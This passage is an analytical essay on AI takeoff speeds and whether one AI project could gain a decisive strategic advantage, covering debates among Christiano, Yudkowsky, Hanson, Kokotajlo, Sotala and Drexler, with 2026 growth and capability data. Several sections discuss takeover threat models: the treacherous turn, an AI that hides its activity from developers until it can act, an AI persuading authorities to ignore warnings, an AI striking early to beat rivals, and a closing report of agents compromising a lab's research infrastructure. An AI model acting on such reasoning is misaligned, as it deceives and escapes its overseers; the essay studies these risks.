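The premise that developers select for usefulness also fits language models imperfectly. Developers first train these models to predict text, and many useful abilities appear as a by-product. The writer Gwern pointed out that if a model with a text-prediction score of 0.95, where lower is better, is a toy and one at 0.90 is largely useless, it isn't obvious that one at 0.80 will be useful. Prediction could therefore improve smoothly while usefulness changes suddenly. Christiano responded that he would predict gradual change in other measures too, including revenue, the number of jobs AI does and any benchmark in current use. METR's measure of task length,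 which is much closer to usefulness than a prediction score is, has since risen steeply but without a large jump.

### Yudkowsky's objections in 2021

In September 2021, Yudkowsky went through *Takeoff speeds* passage by passage in an online chat and then argued with Christiano directly. He mainly objected to the premise that a slightly worse system has almost as large an effect. He argued that a system can have 95% of the technology and much less than 10% of the impact. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers had prototypes, but none that flew 80% as well as the Flyer.

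Christiano replied that individual projects go from useless to useful all the time, but that the best system in the world rarely does, because leading projects have already made the easy improvements. He explained the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat top human Go players, by noting that single programmers had set the previous standard before a large laboratory took up the problem. He expected far fewer such cases in an industry spending trillions of dollars.

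Yudkowsky doubted that the money would go to the right research. Investment in transport as a whole did not stop two bicycle makers from building the first aeroplane, and a trillion-dollar AI industry might likewise neglect the line of research that matters most. The most capable models of 2026 come from heavily funded laboratories working on the kind of system that attracts most of the money. This seems closer to what Christiano expected, though a surprise could still come from elsewhere.

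Yudkowsky also objected that small differences near a threshold can have enormous effects. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron produces an average of 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out, but if it produces 1.001, the reaction grows until something stops it. A nearly critical reactor did come before the first critical one, but only by about an hour. By analogy, an AI that is mediocre at improving AI might come a month or less before one that is great at it.

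Alexander found this comparison hard to apply because nothing in AI research corresponds to the loss of neutrons. Any system that can keep improving itself will eventually become much more capable, and the question is how long each step takes. He also thought AI could plainly make partial contributions to research, since interns in some laboratories do much of the work and leave the hard problems to a professor. To defend an abrupt threshold, Yudkowsky has to assume that AI helps a little, stays at that level for a long time, and then takes over the whole job. Alexander saw no particular evidence for such a plateau.

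A threshold in behaviour is more plausible than one in research ability. An AI that can hide 95% of its activity from its developers has a reason to wait, but it may have a reason to act once it can hide everything. Yudkowsky added that if a weaker system started avoiding whatever its operators would object to, the operators would probably take this for good behaviour. A sudden change from waiting to acting is Bostrom's treacherous turn, and it can happen even if every ability improves smoothly. Christiano's premises are about what systems can do, so they don't rule it out.

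Yudkowsky's third objection was that regulation would limit how much AI could speed up economic growth. An AI might design a vaccine in a day, but approval would take as long as before. Governments could keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the technology worked, and could keep blocking new houses even if robots could build them cheaply. But a dangerous AI would not wait for permission. He therefore expected world output to keep growing at an ordinary rate, perhaps 5% a year, until AI abruptly killed everyone.

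Christiano answered that people could still build many things in quantity, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and power lines. Some places might forbid this, but he thought it improbable that the whole world would. He conceded that a very fast takeoff would be likely if people refused for a long time to use AI to speed up AI research and then changed their minds.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had great trouble finding a bet. Christiano proposed betting that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if AI clearly caused it, would look like the beginning of Christiano's story. But Yudkowsky could win that bet only if the world ended. Months later they settled on a bet about how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky thought an early win slightly more likely than Christiano did.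 Alexander could not see how the bet related to the rest of the argument. An early win would show that AI was improving faster than Christiano expected, but the improvement could still be smooth.

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a slow takeoff, as Christiano defined it, at 69%, about four percentage points lower than before the debate.

### What the definition implies about growth

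Christiano later commented on the forum post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, which argues that AI's contribution to the economy could grow steadily for years and still be too small to see in the statistics until just before it takes over. His comment set out a simple model showing when this would happen.

Suppose that AI can do anything people can, so that the two simply add up: total output is human output plus AI output. Hold human output at 100, and let AI output A multiply by g every year. The first one-year doubling starts when next year's total is twice this year's:

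100 + gA = 2 × (100 + A), so A = 100 / (g − 2)

If AI output triples each year (g = 3), the doubling starts when AI output reaches 100, the same as human output. If AI output grows tenfold each year, the doubling starts when AI output reaches 12.5. The table shows both cases from four years before the doubling starts to one year after.

| Years from the start of the first one-year doubling | Total output, AI tripling yearly | Growth over the year | Total output, AI growing tenfold yearly | Growth over the year |
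|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 101.2 | | 100.0 | |
| −3 | 103.7 | 2.4% | 100.0 | 0.01% |
| −2 | 111.1 | 7% | 100.1 | 0.1% |
| −1 | 133.3 | 20% | 101.3 | 1.1% |
| 0 | 200.0 | 50% | 112.5 | 11% |
| +1 | 400.0 | 100% | 225.0 | 100% |

If AI output triples each year, total output rises from 101.2 to 200 in the four years before the one-year doubling begins. That is just short of a doubling, but if human output also grew by an ordinary 3% a year, the total would grow about 2.2-fold over those four years, so the takeoff is slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold each year, total output rises by only 12.5% in the four years, nearly all of it in the last year. The takeoff is then fast by definition, even though AI output grows smoothly and exponentially in both cases.

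In this model, the speed of takeoff depends on whether AI output grows by more or less than about threefold a year. Christiano thought it was already growing more than threefold a year when he wrote the comment. METR's time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, but they measure the length of tasks, which may have little to do with the value of output.

Christiano expected reality to be slower than the model for several reasons. The most important is that people and AI are partly complements, meaning they produce more together than they would separately. An AI that can do nine-tenths of a job makes the worker more productive long before it can do the whole job, but the remaining tenth limits how much output can rise. He thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that AI's difficulty with long tasks would make the takeoff clearly slow even without any other complementarity. Computers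 and other capital would also take time to build, and doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the speed of research. Finally, part of the rapid growth in AI came from rapidly rising investment, which can't keep rising that fast indefinitely.

Other considerations suggest faster progress. Few people work on AI research, but a large share of AI systems might. If half of all AI labour went into improving AI, research could speed up noticeably once AI did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions. The economic return to running more AI might also rise as the systems improved, which would make AI output grow faster.

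Weighing these, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff by this definition from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Most of that probability was on borderline cases, where a slightly different growth rate would have made the takeoff slow. Over the same period, his probability of an abrupt leap without capable precursors fell to below 10%.

Christiano suggested revenue as a better sign of whether takeoff would be slow or fast. If AI systems earned tens of trillions of dollars a year before they transformed the economy, he thought a slow takeoff very likely. If they earned only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend heavily on how one valued speculative investment in AI, and also on how one valued AI research compared with other work. The same events could therefore count as a fast or a slow takeoff, depending on those valuations.

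### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and the contact author of AI Impacts' study of past doublings, objected to using world output at all. He argued that people who want to prevent a catastrophe should care about the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. Different AI abilities could lead to that point and to faster growth, with different delays, so either might come years before the other.

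Kokotajlo lists many ways the point of no return could come first. The skills needed to win in politics or war might be easier for AI to learn than those needed to run a whole economy. New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems, and an AI that costs a million dollars a day could be worth using as a political faction's secret strategist but too expensive to replace office workers. Factories and robots take years to build, but Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI for themselves rather than sell it. An AI with bad goals might not even have to seize anything if it could persuade the authorities to keep ignoring the people who warned about it, because delay would work in its favor.

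Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. World output still seemed to be on its old trend, and growth didn't pick up much until about 1850. He warns against relying heavily on the analogy. The example is good evidence that power can shift long before world output shows it, but weak evidence about suddenness, because the conquests had been going on for two centuries.

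He proposed judging the speed of a takeoff by five conditions before the point of no return: whether smaller failures give warning, whether the important AI systems differ from one another, whether many people are worried, whether progress is spread over many projects, and whether the world is already changing in strange ways. The more of these conditions hold, the slower the takeoff.

In one of his two test cases, profitable AI products and small disasters have alarmed everyone for years, but most of the technology is not yet in wide use when an AI passes the point of no return. Economic growth then goes from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%, so the takeoff is slow by his conditions but fast by Christiano's definition. In the other case, a government gathers most of its country's computing power and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. The AI is clever enough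 to neutralise its opponents but too expensive to transform the economy, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, even though the decisive system arrived with little warning.

Kokotajlo admits that his five conditions are harder to measure than output. His argument weakens Christiano's definition more than Christiano's premises. In the case with years of warnings, weaker AI comes first, as Christiano predicted. People who watched the technology would have warning, and only those waiting for the growth figures would be surprised.

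### World output and productivity in 2026

By Christiano's measure, no takeoff was visible in 2026. In October, the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.1% for 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025, and 3.4% for 2027. It also forecast US growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, as Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*. At 3.1% a year, output takes about 23 years to double. The 2027 forecast assumes that the boom in demand for AI will moderate, so it isn't evidence that a takeoff won't start.

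American productivity looked somewhat stronger. Newsroom America reported in *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) that output per hour in businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter. Quarterly rates vary a lot, however, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported an increase of 2.1% over the full year in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. At that pace, output per hour doubles in about 33 years.

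In 2026, AI affected the world economy largely through spending on building it. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) reports the IMF's view that AI investment was offsetting the energy shock from the war in the Middle East. The IMF's managing director said AI hardware and related products made up more than a tenth of world trade in goods (中国证券报 [China Securities Journal], *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性*, 2026). Spending on chips, data centres and power supplies had also raised demand for land, energy and skilled workers. In 2021, Christiano had told Yudkowsky to expect something like this, with enormous investment and rising prices for what the industry needs. Yudkowsky had replied that bureaucratic obstacles would keep most of the investment from raising output.

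So far the figures are consistent with both views. According to the same report, AI makes people much more efficient at particular tasks but has had a fairly limited effect on whole economies. This could be explained by regulation or by the ordinary delay before businesses learn to use a new technology, which Christiano also expected for weak AI. Even in the fund's scenario of high returns on AI investment, world output in 2029 is only 0.6% above the baseline forecast. In a slow takeoff, world output would at some point double in four years.

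But a takeoff could still begin soon even if growth figures look normal. Suppose AI's own output adds half a percentage point to world growth in some year, which would be hard to distinguish from the effects of oil prices and war. In Christiano's model, the first one-year doubling of world output begins about four and a half years after that year ends if AI output triples yearly, or about 16 months after if it grows tenfold yearly.

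## Whether one project could outgrow the rest of the world

Even if weaker AI transforms the economy first, as Christiano expects, one developer could still end up stronger than everyone else combined. Hanson gave the main argument against this on his blog in July 2014, soon after reading *Superintelligence*. He had always found it plausible that machines would eventually do nearly every mental task better than people, and he later wrote that he expected rapid change once AI could replace most workers. But he found it hard to accept a local explosion, in which a small project's machine that usually loses to one person with ordinary tools becomes able to take over the world within weeks.

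### Thousands of parts and a market for them

Hanson takes "intelligence" to mean average ability across many mental tasks. In his account, human brains do well because evolution filled them with well-honed modules, and most tasks use several modules at once. Software is similar. Programmers have spent decades building libraries of modules, and much of their work is adapting old ones to slightly different settings. A system that innovates far better than the rest of the world would therefore need much better versions of thousands of modules. Hanson thought a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could not produce nearly that much innovation. However, today's general-purpose models look less like collections of separate modules than he expected.

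A team that improves a module usually sells access to it, which funds the team's next project and lets the buyers build on the improvement. A project that keeps its improvements to itself stops others from using them, but it also earns less money to grow with. Hanson thought Bostrom had neglected this, because the book's graph of a takeoff shows the ability of one person and of all humanity as flat lines, as if everybody else's tools had almost stopped improving. That reading is a little unfair, since Bostrom deliberately fixes both levels at their present-day values.

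Hanson mainly asked what would let one small project innovate so much faster than a world that is already trying as hard as it can. Feedback from better software would not be enough if rivals benefited from it nearly as much. He also didn't expect a secret insight to make the difference. In nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw one reasonable architecture, or overall system design, perform hugely better than another.

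Hanson compared the idea that one project could outgrow the rest of the world to a mistake someone might have made in the year 1000. If they had heard that industry was coming and that it involved iron and coal, they might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it in the town square until everyone bowed. But industry needed thousands of inventions and thousands of people in thousands of places. Hanson allowed an exception for brain emulations. An emulation is not very useful until it works properly, so the first good one could bring a sudden gain.

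### When feedback changes who is ahead

The point about feedback can be written as an equation. Let sᵢ be project i's share of the world's total capability, gᵢ the growth rate of its capability, and ḡ the average growth rate of all projects, weighted by their shares. Then:

dsᵢ/dt = sᵢ × (gᵢ − ḡ)

If AI tools speed up everyone's research equally, gᵢ equals ḡ and no project's share changes, even if growth becomes explosive. A project with 1% of the world's capability still has 1% after everyone's capability has grown a thousandfold.

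To go from 1% to half of the total, the project has to outgrow the rest of the world 99-fold. Doing that in four weeks means doubling about every four days. Hanson put the doubling time of the world economy at fifteen years, so the project would have to grow about 1,300 times as fast.

The result is different if each project learns only from its own work. Suppose two projects share nothing, and each improves at a rate proportional to the square of its own ability, as in Bostrom's example in which research gets easier as the machine gets smarter. One project starts 20% ahead, and the follower's curve would reach infinity after ten months. After eight months, the leader has improved 25-fold and the follower only fivefold, so the leader is six times as capable as the follower. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, the leader would still be 20% ahead.

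Hanson and Bostrom could therefore agree on the strength of the feedback and still disagree about who wins. The outcome depends on how much of a project's improvement comes from its own secret work rather than from tools and ideas its rivals can also use.

### How lumpy progress is

A project could also pull ahead by making one very large discovery. Hanson calls progress "lumpy" if it comes in a few big pieces instead of many small ones, and by 2018 he considered lumpy progress the main reason anyone might expect one AI project to get far ahead of the others.

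Luck can give one project a larger lead when progress comes from a few large discoveries than when it comes from many small ones. Suppose two equally good teams compete, and each discovery goes to one or the other by chance. If there are ten discoveries in all, the typical gap between the teams is about three, or roughly a third of all progress. If there are 10,000, the typical gap is about 100, or 1%.

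Hanson argued from several kinds of evidence that most progress comes in small pieces. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he cited research finding that innovation in general consists mostly of many small improvements, with an occasional bigger one. The performance of the best locomotive, for example, has risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, and the biggest jumps account for a small part of the total gain. AI Impacts' own study of discontinuities later had similar results.

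Hanson's most precise evidence came from citation counts. When each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year, most fields have nearly the same distribution, and the few most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of the total. In March 2018 he proposed that if AI research were unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually unequal, and he expected that they were not.

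This test is weaker than it looks. Hanson noted that citations might depend only on how a paper ranks within its field, in which case every field would have the same distribution, however large its best discoveries were. He thought this would be a surprising coincidence and wanted to see evidence for it. But citations measure how much other researchers use a paper, which may be a poor guide to how much power a discovery gives to whoever has it first. Hanson also accepted that nuclear weapons were a big lump, and counting citations in physics would not have shown that.

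Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that surpassed centuries of human Go knowledge without using any of it, as evidence on the other side. Hanson agreed that the gain was large but replied that one big earthquake shouldn't much change your estimate of how big earthquakes usually are. Two such gains in a row would be stronger evidence. In the interview, he recalled an analysis that found Go programs ahead of their trend over time but on trend for the computing power they used. If that is right, part of the jump came from spending more, which a rival with enough money could also do.

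Hanson told AI Impacts that he would also change his mind if better architectures turned out to make systems vastly better. A 10% improvement is worth having but leaves rivals close behind, whereas somebody who found an architecture that improved a system by a factor of 10 or 100 could suddenly be far ahead. He suggested measuring the effect of architecture directly by having people build systems with different architectures and different amounts of effort.

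### The forecast of a century or more

In the same interview, Hanson said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. AI researchers asked directly tend to say 40 or 50 years, but he put more trust in asking them how far their own specialty had come in the past twenty years and extrapolating from their answers.

This forecast also depended on how lumpy AI progress would be. If AI needs one huge discovery that arrives on average after 200 years, there is about a 0.5% chance that it arrives next year, and Hanson agreed that this would justify preparing now. If AI needs many small steps, the date varies much less around the average, so an early arrival is very unlikely. Bergal (2019), one of the interviewers, thought Hanson's long timeline explained a lot of his disagreement with people who work on AI risk about how much attention the subject should get.

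The forecast has fared badly. Seven years later, AI models could finish software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. But the claim that no project will outgrow the rest doesn't depend on how soon progress comes. Small steps can follow one another very quickly, and the equation for shares is the same whether growth takes a century or a year. The two claims are connected only through Hanson's belief that intelligence needs very many separate tools. The speed of recent progress is some evidence against that belief, and so weaker evidence against his view that progress will stay spread across many projects.

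### Many small gains in one place

Even if every discovery is small, one project might make many and keep them. Hanson (2019) discussed this in *How Lumpy AI Services?* while reviewing Drexler's model of AI as a growing set of task-focused services. He distinguished the lumpiness of innovation from the lumpiness of tasks, meaning how much work it is efficient for one system to do. He compared the fear of a few enormous AI systems with Marx's prediction that a few enormous firms would run the economy. Economists have since studied why firms make some things themselves and buy others. Making something in-house tends to be better when it needs close coordination with a firm's central decisions or when a contract for it would be hard to write. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient, and most scholars no longer expect unregulated firms to become huge.

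The comparison helps Hanson only if AI developers have no unusual reason to keep work in-house. Research tools that help build better research tools faster could be such a reason. Drexler, who agreed with Hanson about much else, acknowledged this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects AI research to remain spread over many groups, and finds it hard to imagine one system more capable than everything outside it. But he also writes that if fast-improving private tools drive the acceleration, this "could favor the emergence of wide gaps between competing groups". A leader far enough ahead in strategic planning, hacking or economic production could then gain a decisive strategic advantage.

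This is close to Hanson's own UberTool, an imaginary company that improves its tools in secret. Drexler's concession matters because his model has no self-improving agent. The gap opens between organisations that all automate research in the same way, because one of them has better tools that the others can't buy.

### Kokotajlo's argument from hoarded ideas

Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) developed the case in more detail. He granted Christiano's expectation that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project or a single AI would become able to take over the world.

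He first argued from history that a thirty-year lead would several times have been enough to conquer the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the world of 1910. If everything moves 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years should be enough. A reader objected that the German tanks would soon have run out of fuel, because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied them. A country's strength depends partly on what the rest of the world produces, so the thirty-year figure is very uncertain.

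Kokotajlo argues that a project could win without innovating faster than everybody else combined. In his model, each project can use all public innovations plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets has the most innovations to work with, even if the rest of the world produces far more new ideas in total. That project also improves slightly faster than the others, so it adds to its secrets faster than they do.

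To outgrow the rest of the world, the leading project has to keep its secrets and fund its work. Kokotajlo expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying, since people and institutions would stay much the same. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. DeepMind was losing something like a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept covering the losses.

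In the scenario he thought reasonably likely, the leading companies stop publishing and one of them has a one-year lead. Spying, leaks and sales reduce that lead to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. This is an arithmetic error. At 10 to 100 times the pace of the Industrial Revolution, six months corresponds to 5 to 50 years, so the scenario reaches his thirty-year threshold only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

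Christiano replied in the comments with a version of Hanson's point about trade. A company sells access to its technology and spends the money on developing more. If AI made the economy grow very fast, a company that sold nothing would soon have less computing power than its rivals. He agreed that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but he doubted that a single company could.

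Kokotajlo answered that a government could tax the whole booming economy to pay for a secret project. The researcher Wei Dai suggested that a company could sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Selling access this way removes much of the conflict between secrecy and revenue in Hanson's argument, and the leading AI companies now sell their best models like this.

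### What a six-month lead is worth

How much a lead in time matters depends on the pace of progress. If capability doubles every T months and the follower is L months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of:

2^(L/T)

A project with a six-month lead is about 1.2 times as capable as its follower if capability doubles every two years, and four times as capable if it doubles every three months. The larger gap doesn't require a sudden jump, and the follower still reaches every level exactly six months after the leader.

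A few months after his original argument, Kokotajlo noticed that he had assumed too easily that a lead would stay the same length. He had treated a lead measured in ideas as if it were measured in time. If the leader has 300 secret ideas and its rivals discover 100 a year, the rivals need three years to catch up. If they speed up to 1,000 ideas a year, they need less than four months.

The outcome then depends on where new ideas come from. If every project keeps all its ideas to itself, the projects are like two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If nine-tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which helps every project equally, the leader's head start in time shrinks a lot. Keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year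 lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

In the example above, going from a two-year to a three-month doubling time makes progress eight times as fast. If the lag shrinks in proportion, six months becomes about three weeks, and the leader is still only 1.2 times as capable as the followers, which is Hanson's result again. The fourfold gap appears only if followers stay six months behind while everything else speeds up.

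Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in its original form, but he still thought a single company might win if it did roughly 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

### Winning without being far ahead

Some of the disagreement is about how large an advantage a takeover requires. Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, argued that a very rapid rise to superhuman intelligence would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage but isn't necessary. An AI needs only to be better at some form of attack than humanity is at defending against it. Defenders have to stop every attack, so a small edge in one field, such as biological warfare, might be enough.

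How small depends on the AI's goals and needs. An AI that doesn't care about human lives can use cruder methods than one that does. But an AI that runs on electricity from human-operated power stations would lose its power supply if it destroyed the economy, unless it could rebuild what it needs. A reader pointed out that this protection weakens as the economy becomes more automated.

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, added that several competing AIs could be dangerous even if none of them could win outright. He introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for enough power to cause a global catastrophe with at least ten million deaths. Competition can also give an AI a reason to act early. For example, an AI might have a 20% chance of succeeding now and a 40% chance in a year, but face a 60% chance that a rival acts first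 and ruins its plans. Waiting would cut its chance to 16%, so it would do better to act now.

Sotala also describes a gradual takeover in which companies and governments hand over one decision after another to AIs because the AIs do the work well and make money, until everybody depends on them. This could happen without a sudden jump or a leading project.

If Hanson's argument is correct, a single winner is unlikely, but these outcomes could still happen. He recognised part of this problem in 2018, when he wrote that keeping values from drifting in a world of many comparable AI systems would require strong global governance, which he didn't expect soon.

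### The gaps between developers in 2026

The leading AI companies had models of similar capability in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one capability index. The table uses Epoch's May data to show the best model from each of four large American developers and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run).

| Developer | Model | Released in 2026 | Score | Uncertainty range |
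|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 |
| Moonshot (open-weight) | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

The ranges overlap so much that even the order is uncertain. OpenAI's best models had gained about five points since December, and at that pace Google was a little over two months behind and Meta about three and a half. By the central estimates, Google led in November 2025, OpenAI in December, Google again in late February and OpenAI again from early March. No company was pulling steadily ahead, which is what Hanson would have predicted.

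Open-weight models were further behind. Epoch AI estimated that they lagged by an average of four months in early 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found in June that the best open model, GLM-5.2, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be more accurate, because developers can tune their models to public tests, even unintentionally.

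For skills that matter in a conflict, the lag was somewhat longer than Epoch's overall average. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that a British government institute had put open models four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months. Even so, the best open model could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. That supports both Hanson's expectation that capabilities spread and Sotala's warning that they can do damage when many people have them.

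These lags now mean larger gaps in capability than they would have a few years ago. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's latest time horizons do, a developer two months behind has about two-thirds of the leader's capability, one four months behind a little under half, and one seven months behind about a quarter. The comparison is rough, because Epoch's index and METR's horizons measure different things.

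The lags also don't seem to be shrinking as progress speeds up, though they should if most new ideas quickly became public. Epoch AI estimated the overall lag of open models at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and the study of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest in January 2025. This mildly supports Kokotajlo's original assumption, though the data cover a short period and open-weight developers are not the leaders' closest rivals.

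In Bostrom's worked example, the leader needs three months to get from the crossover to strong superintelligence. A rival two months behind would reach the crossover before the leader finished, but one four months behind would not. If the gaps between developers were those of May 2026, Google would reach the crossover in time, but the open-weight developers would not.

These comparisons are mostly between released models. The one system marked as unreleased in Epoch AI's data, Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, has no score. If every company keeps its best system to itself for three months, the gaps between companies stay the same, but the public is three months further behind than the index suggests. If one company holds back much longer than the others, its lead could grow without affecting its public score. In Kokotajlo's scenario, where the leading companies stop publishing and use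 their best tools to build better ones, the gaps in public scores could stay small while the real gap widened.

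## Eric Drexler's model of AI progress without a self-improving agent

A company that uses its best AI tools to build better ones is practising recursive improvement, even if none of the tools rewrites itself. Drexler made this idea central to *Reframing Superintelligence*, published in January 2019 by the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed. Drexler wrote it largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers, as a series of online documents that he shared between December 2016 and November 2018, and in some sections he responds directly to Bostrom's book. The earliest documents came out more than a year before Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*.

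Drexler accepts Good's argument that AI could speed up AI research until progress becomes explosive, but he disputes the assumption that this would happen inside one agent. In his alternative, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), general AI is a growing set of task-focused services, one of which develops new services.

### Automating research one task at a time

Drexler, like Bostrom, assumes that AI will eventually be able to automate any human task. He concludes that AI will eventually automate the parts of AI research that people still do, including devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. He points out that these tasks are only loosely connected and that none of them requires a system that is good at everything. As tools take over more of the tasks, researchers produce better AI with less effort and use some of it to improve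 the tools, in a feedback loop that runs through the whole research community.

In 2017, Drexler could already point to software that tuned the settings of neural networks, found new network designs and discovered better training rules. People still had to define what the software should search through, and he expected fundamental ideas to depend on human insight for some time. But much of research consists of testing slightly new ideas and combining the ones that work well together, and he thought automating this routine work could speed up progress long before machines could produce deep ideas.

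Drexler also thinks the phrase "self-improvement" misleads people into treating learning and competence as one thing. An expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems. Engineers routinely separate the two. A developer can collect data from many cars over millions of miles, train a better driving system centrally, test it, and send every car a fixed new version. The driving system doesn't have to contain the machinery that improves it, so it doesn't have to change while it works.

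The table is adapted from Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico.

| | Self-improving agent | AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Source of improvement | The agent works on itself | AI automates AI research |
| Standard for judging actions | One utility function for everything | A separate objective for each task |
| Effect of stronger optimisation | More power and generality | More effective, more focused work |
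| Takeoff | Autonomous and abrupt | Managed and potentially swift |
| Developers' experience | Unprecedented situation | Extensive, gained in small steps |

Drexler describes AI progress as "potentially swift", whereas Hanson expected many small innovations to take a century or more. Drexler's model has no upper limit on speed, so evidence that AI is improving very fast doesn't count against it.

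### Translation as a service

In this model, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Drexler writes that services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His main example is language translation, where the system receives a text, returns the translated text, and is then finished with the task.

An AI system might need to know a great deal about psychology, history, chemistry and engineering to translate superbly, but that knowledge gives it no reason to care what happens after it returns the text. Drexler writes that well-optimised components "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". If developers select systems for both quality and efficiency, any computation that a system uses for something other than its task counts against it.

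Developing the translator is another bounded task. One service trains candidate systems, others test them, and another collects corrections from users for the next version. Better training methods improve the development service, which then produces better translators, without any service needing a goal about the future of the world.

Drexler argues against Bostrom from Bostrom's own premise that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If so, a superintelligent system can have the goal of finishing a translation. That goal wouldn't give the system a drive to survive and gather resources, because such a drive comes from goals that extend indefinitely into the future.

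Drexler also considers a harder case, a system that designs machines. It has to talk to people, model the world and make plans, the same abilities that make Bostrom's question-answering machine dangerous. Drexler divides the work into stages. One component turns a conversation into a rough concept, another turns the concept into a technical specification, and others generate designs, simulate them and score them. People then choose what to build. He argues that their involvement is part of the service's value, because the purpose is to find out what they want.

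The translation example shows that a difficult task doesn't require an ambitious goal, but it is weaker evidence about what training will produce. Selection for efficiency removes only the wasted computation that developers measure and care about, and a system might acquire unwanted goals that take very little computation to keep. Translation has also developed somewhat differently from how Drexler pictured it, since people now often use general-purpose language models that also write software and give advice. Users still ask for bounded tasks, but one model performs a great many of them.

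### Services first, agents later

Drexler thinks somebody will probably build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that acts as an autonomous agent unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to build one. But he argues that comprehensive services will, or easily could, come first, and that an agent would then add little of practical value.

The claim about order relies on a detail of the classic takeover story, in which an AI becomes good at improving AI before it becomes good at deceiving people or planning a conquest. Drexler argues that at that point its developers would have an excellent tool for AI development and years of experience with slightly weaker versions. The obvious use for it would be the research tasks they already had. Sealing the whole process inside one opaque, self-modifying system would take extra work and prevent them from testing the parts separately.

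Drexler argues that services can do the work people value, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or treating a patient. He adds that "comprehensive" in his model means the same as "general" in AGI, so anyone who names a useful job that only an agent could do has either misunderstood the model or thinks comprehensive services are impossible.

This makes the claim about value nearly true by definition, because an agent can't add anything once services can do everything. Before then, companies may still build agents, because giving one system a broad goal and leaving it to work for a week could be cheaper than building and connecting twenty specialised components. Drexler's argument that the agent only hides the complexity of those components is less persuasive if training can produce that complexity without anyone designing it.

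Competition might also lead developers to remove people from the process to save time. Drexler answered that people who participate in the research loop can slow it down, but those who set its objectives or monitor it for signs of danger can work from outside without delaying it. He thought fast automated research could be safe because basic research on algorithms and training methods need not affect the world directly. Applications do affect it, but they need human guidance anyway.

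OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 was a difficult test for this view, because the AI misbehaved within the research loop itself and better monitoring took time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company discovered agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July it shut down the service that ran its training environments, then brought it back with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

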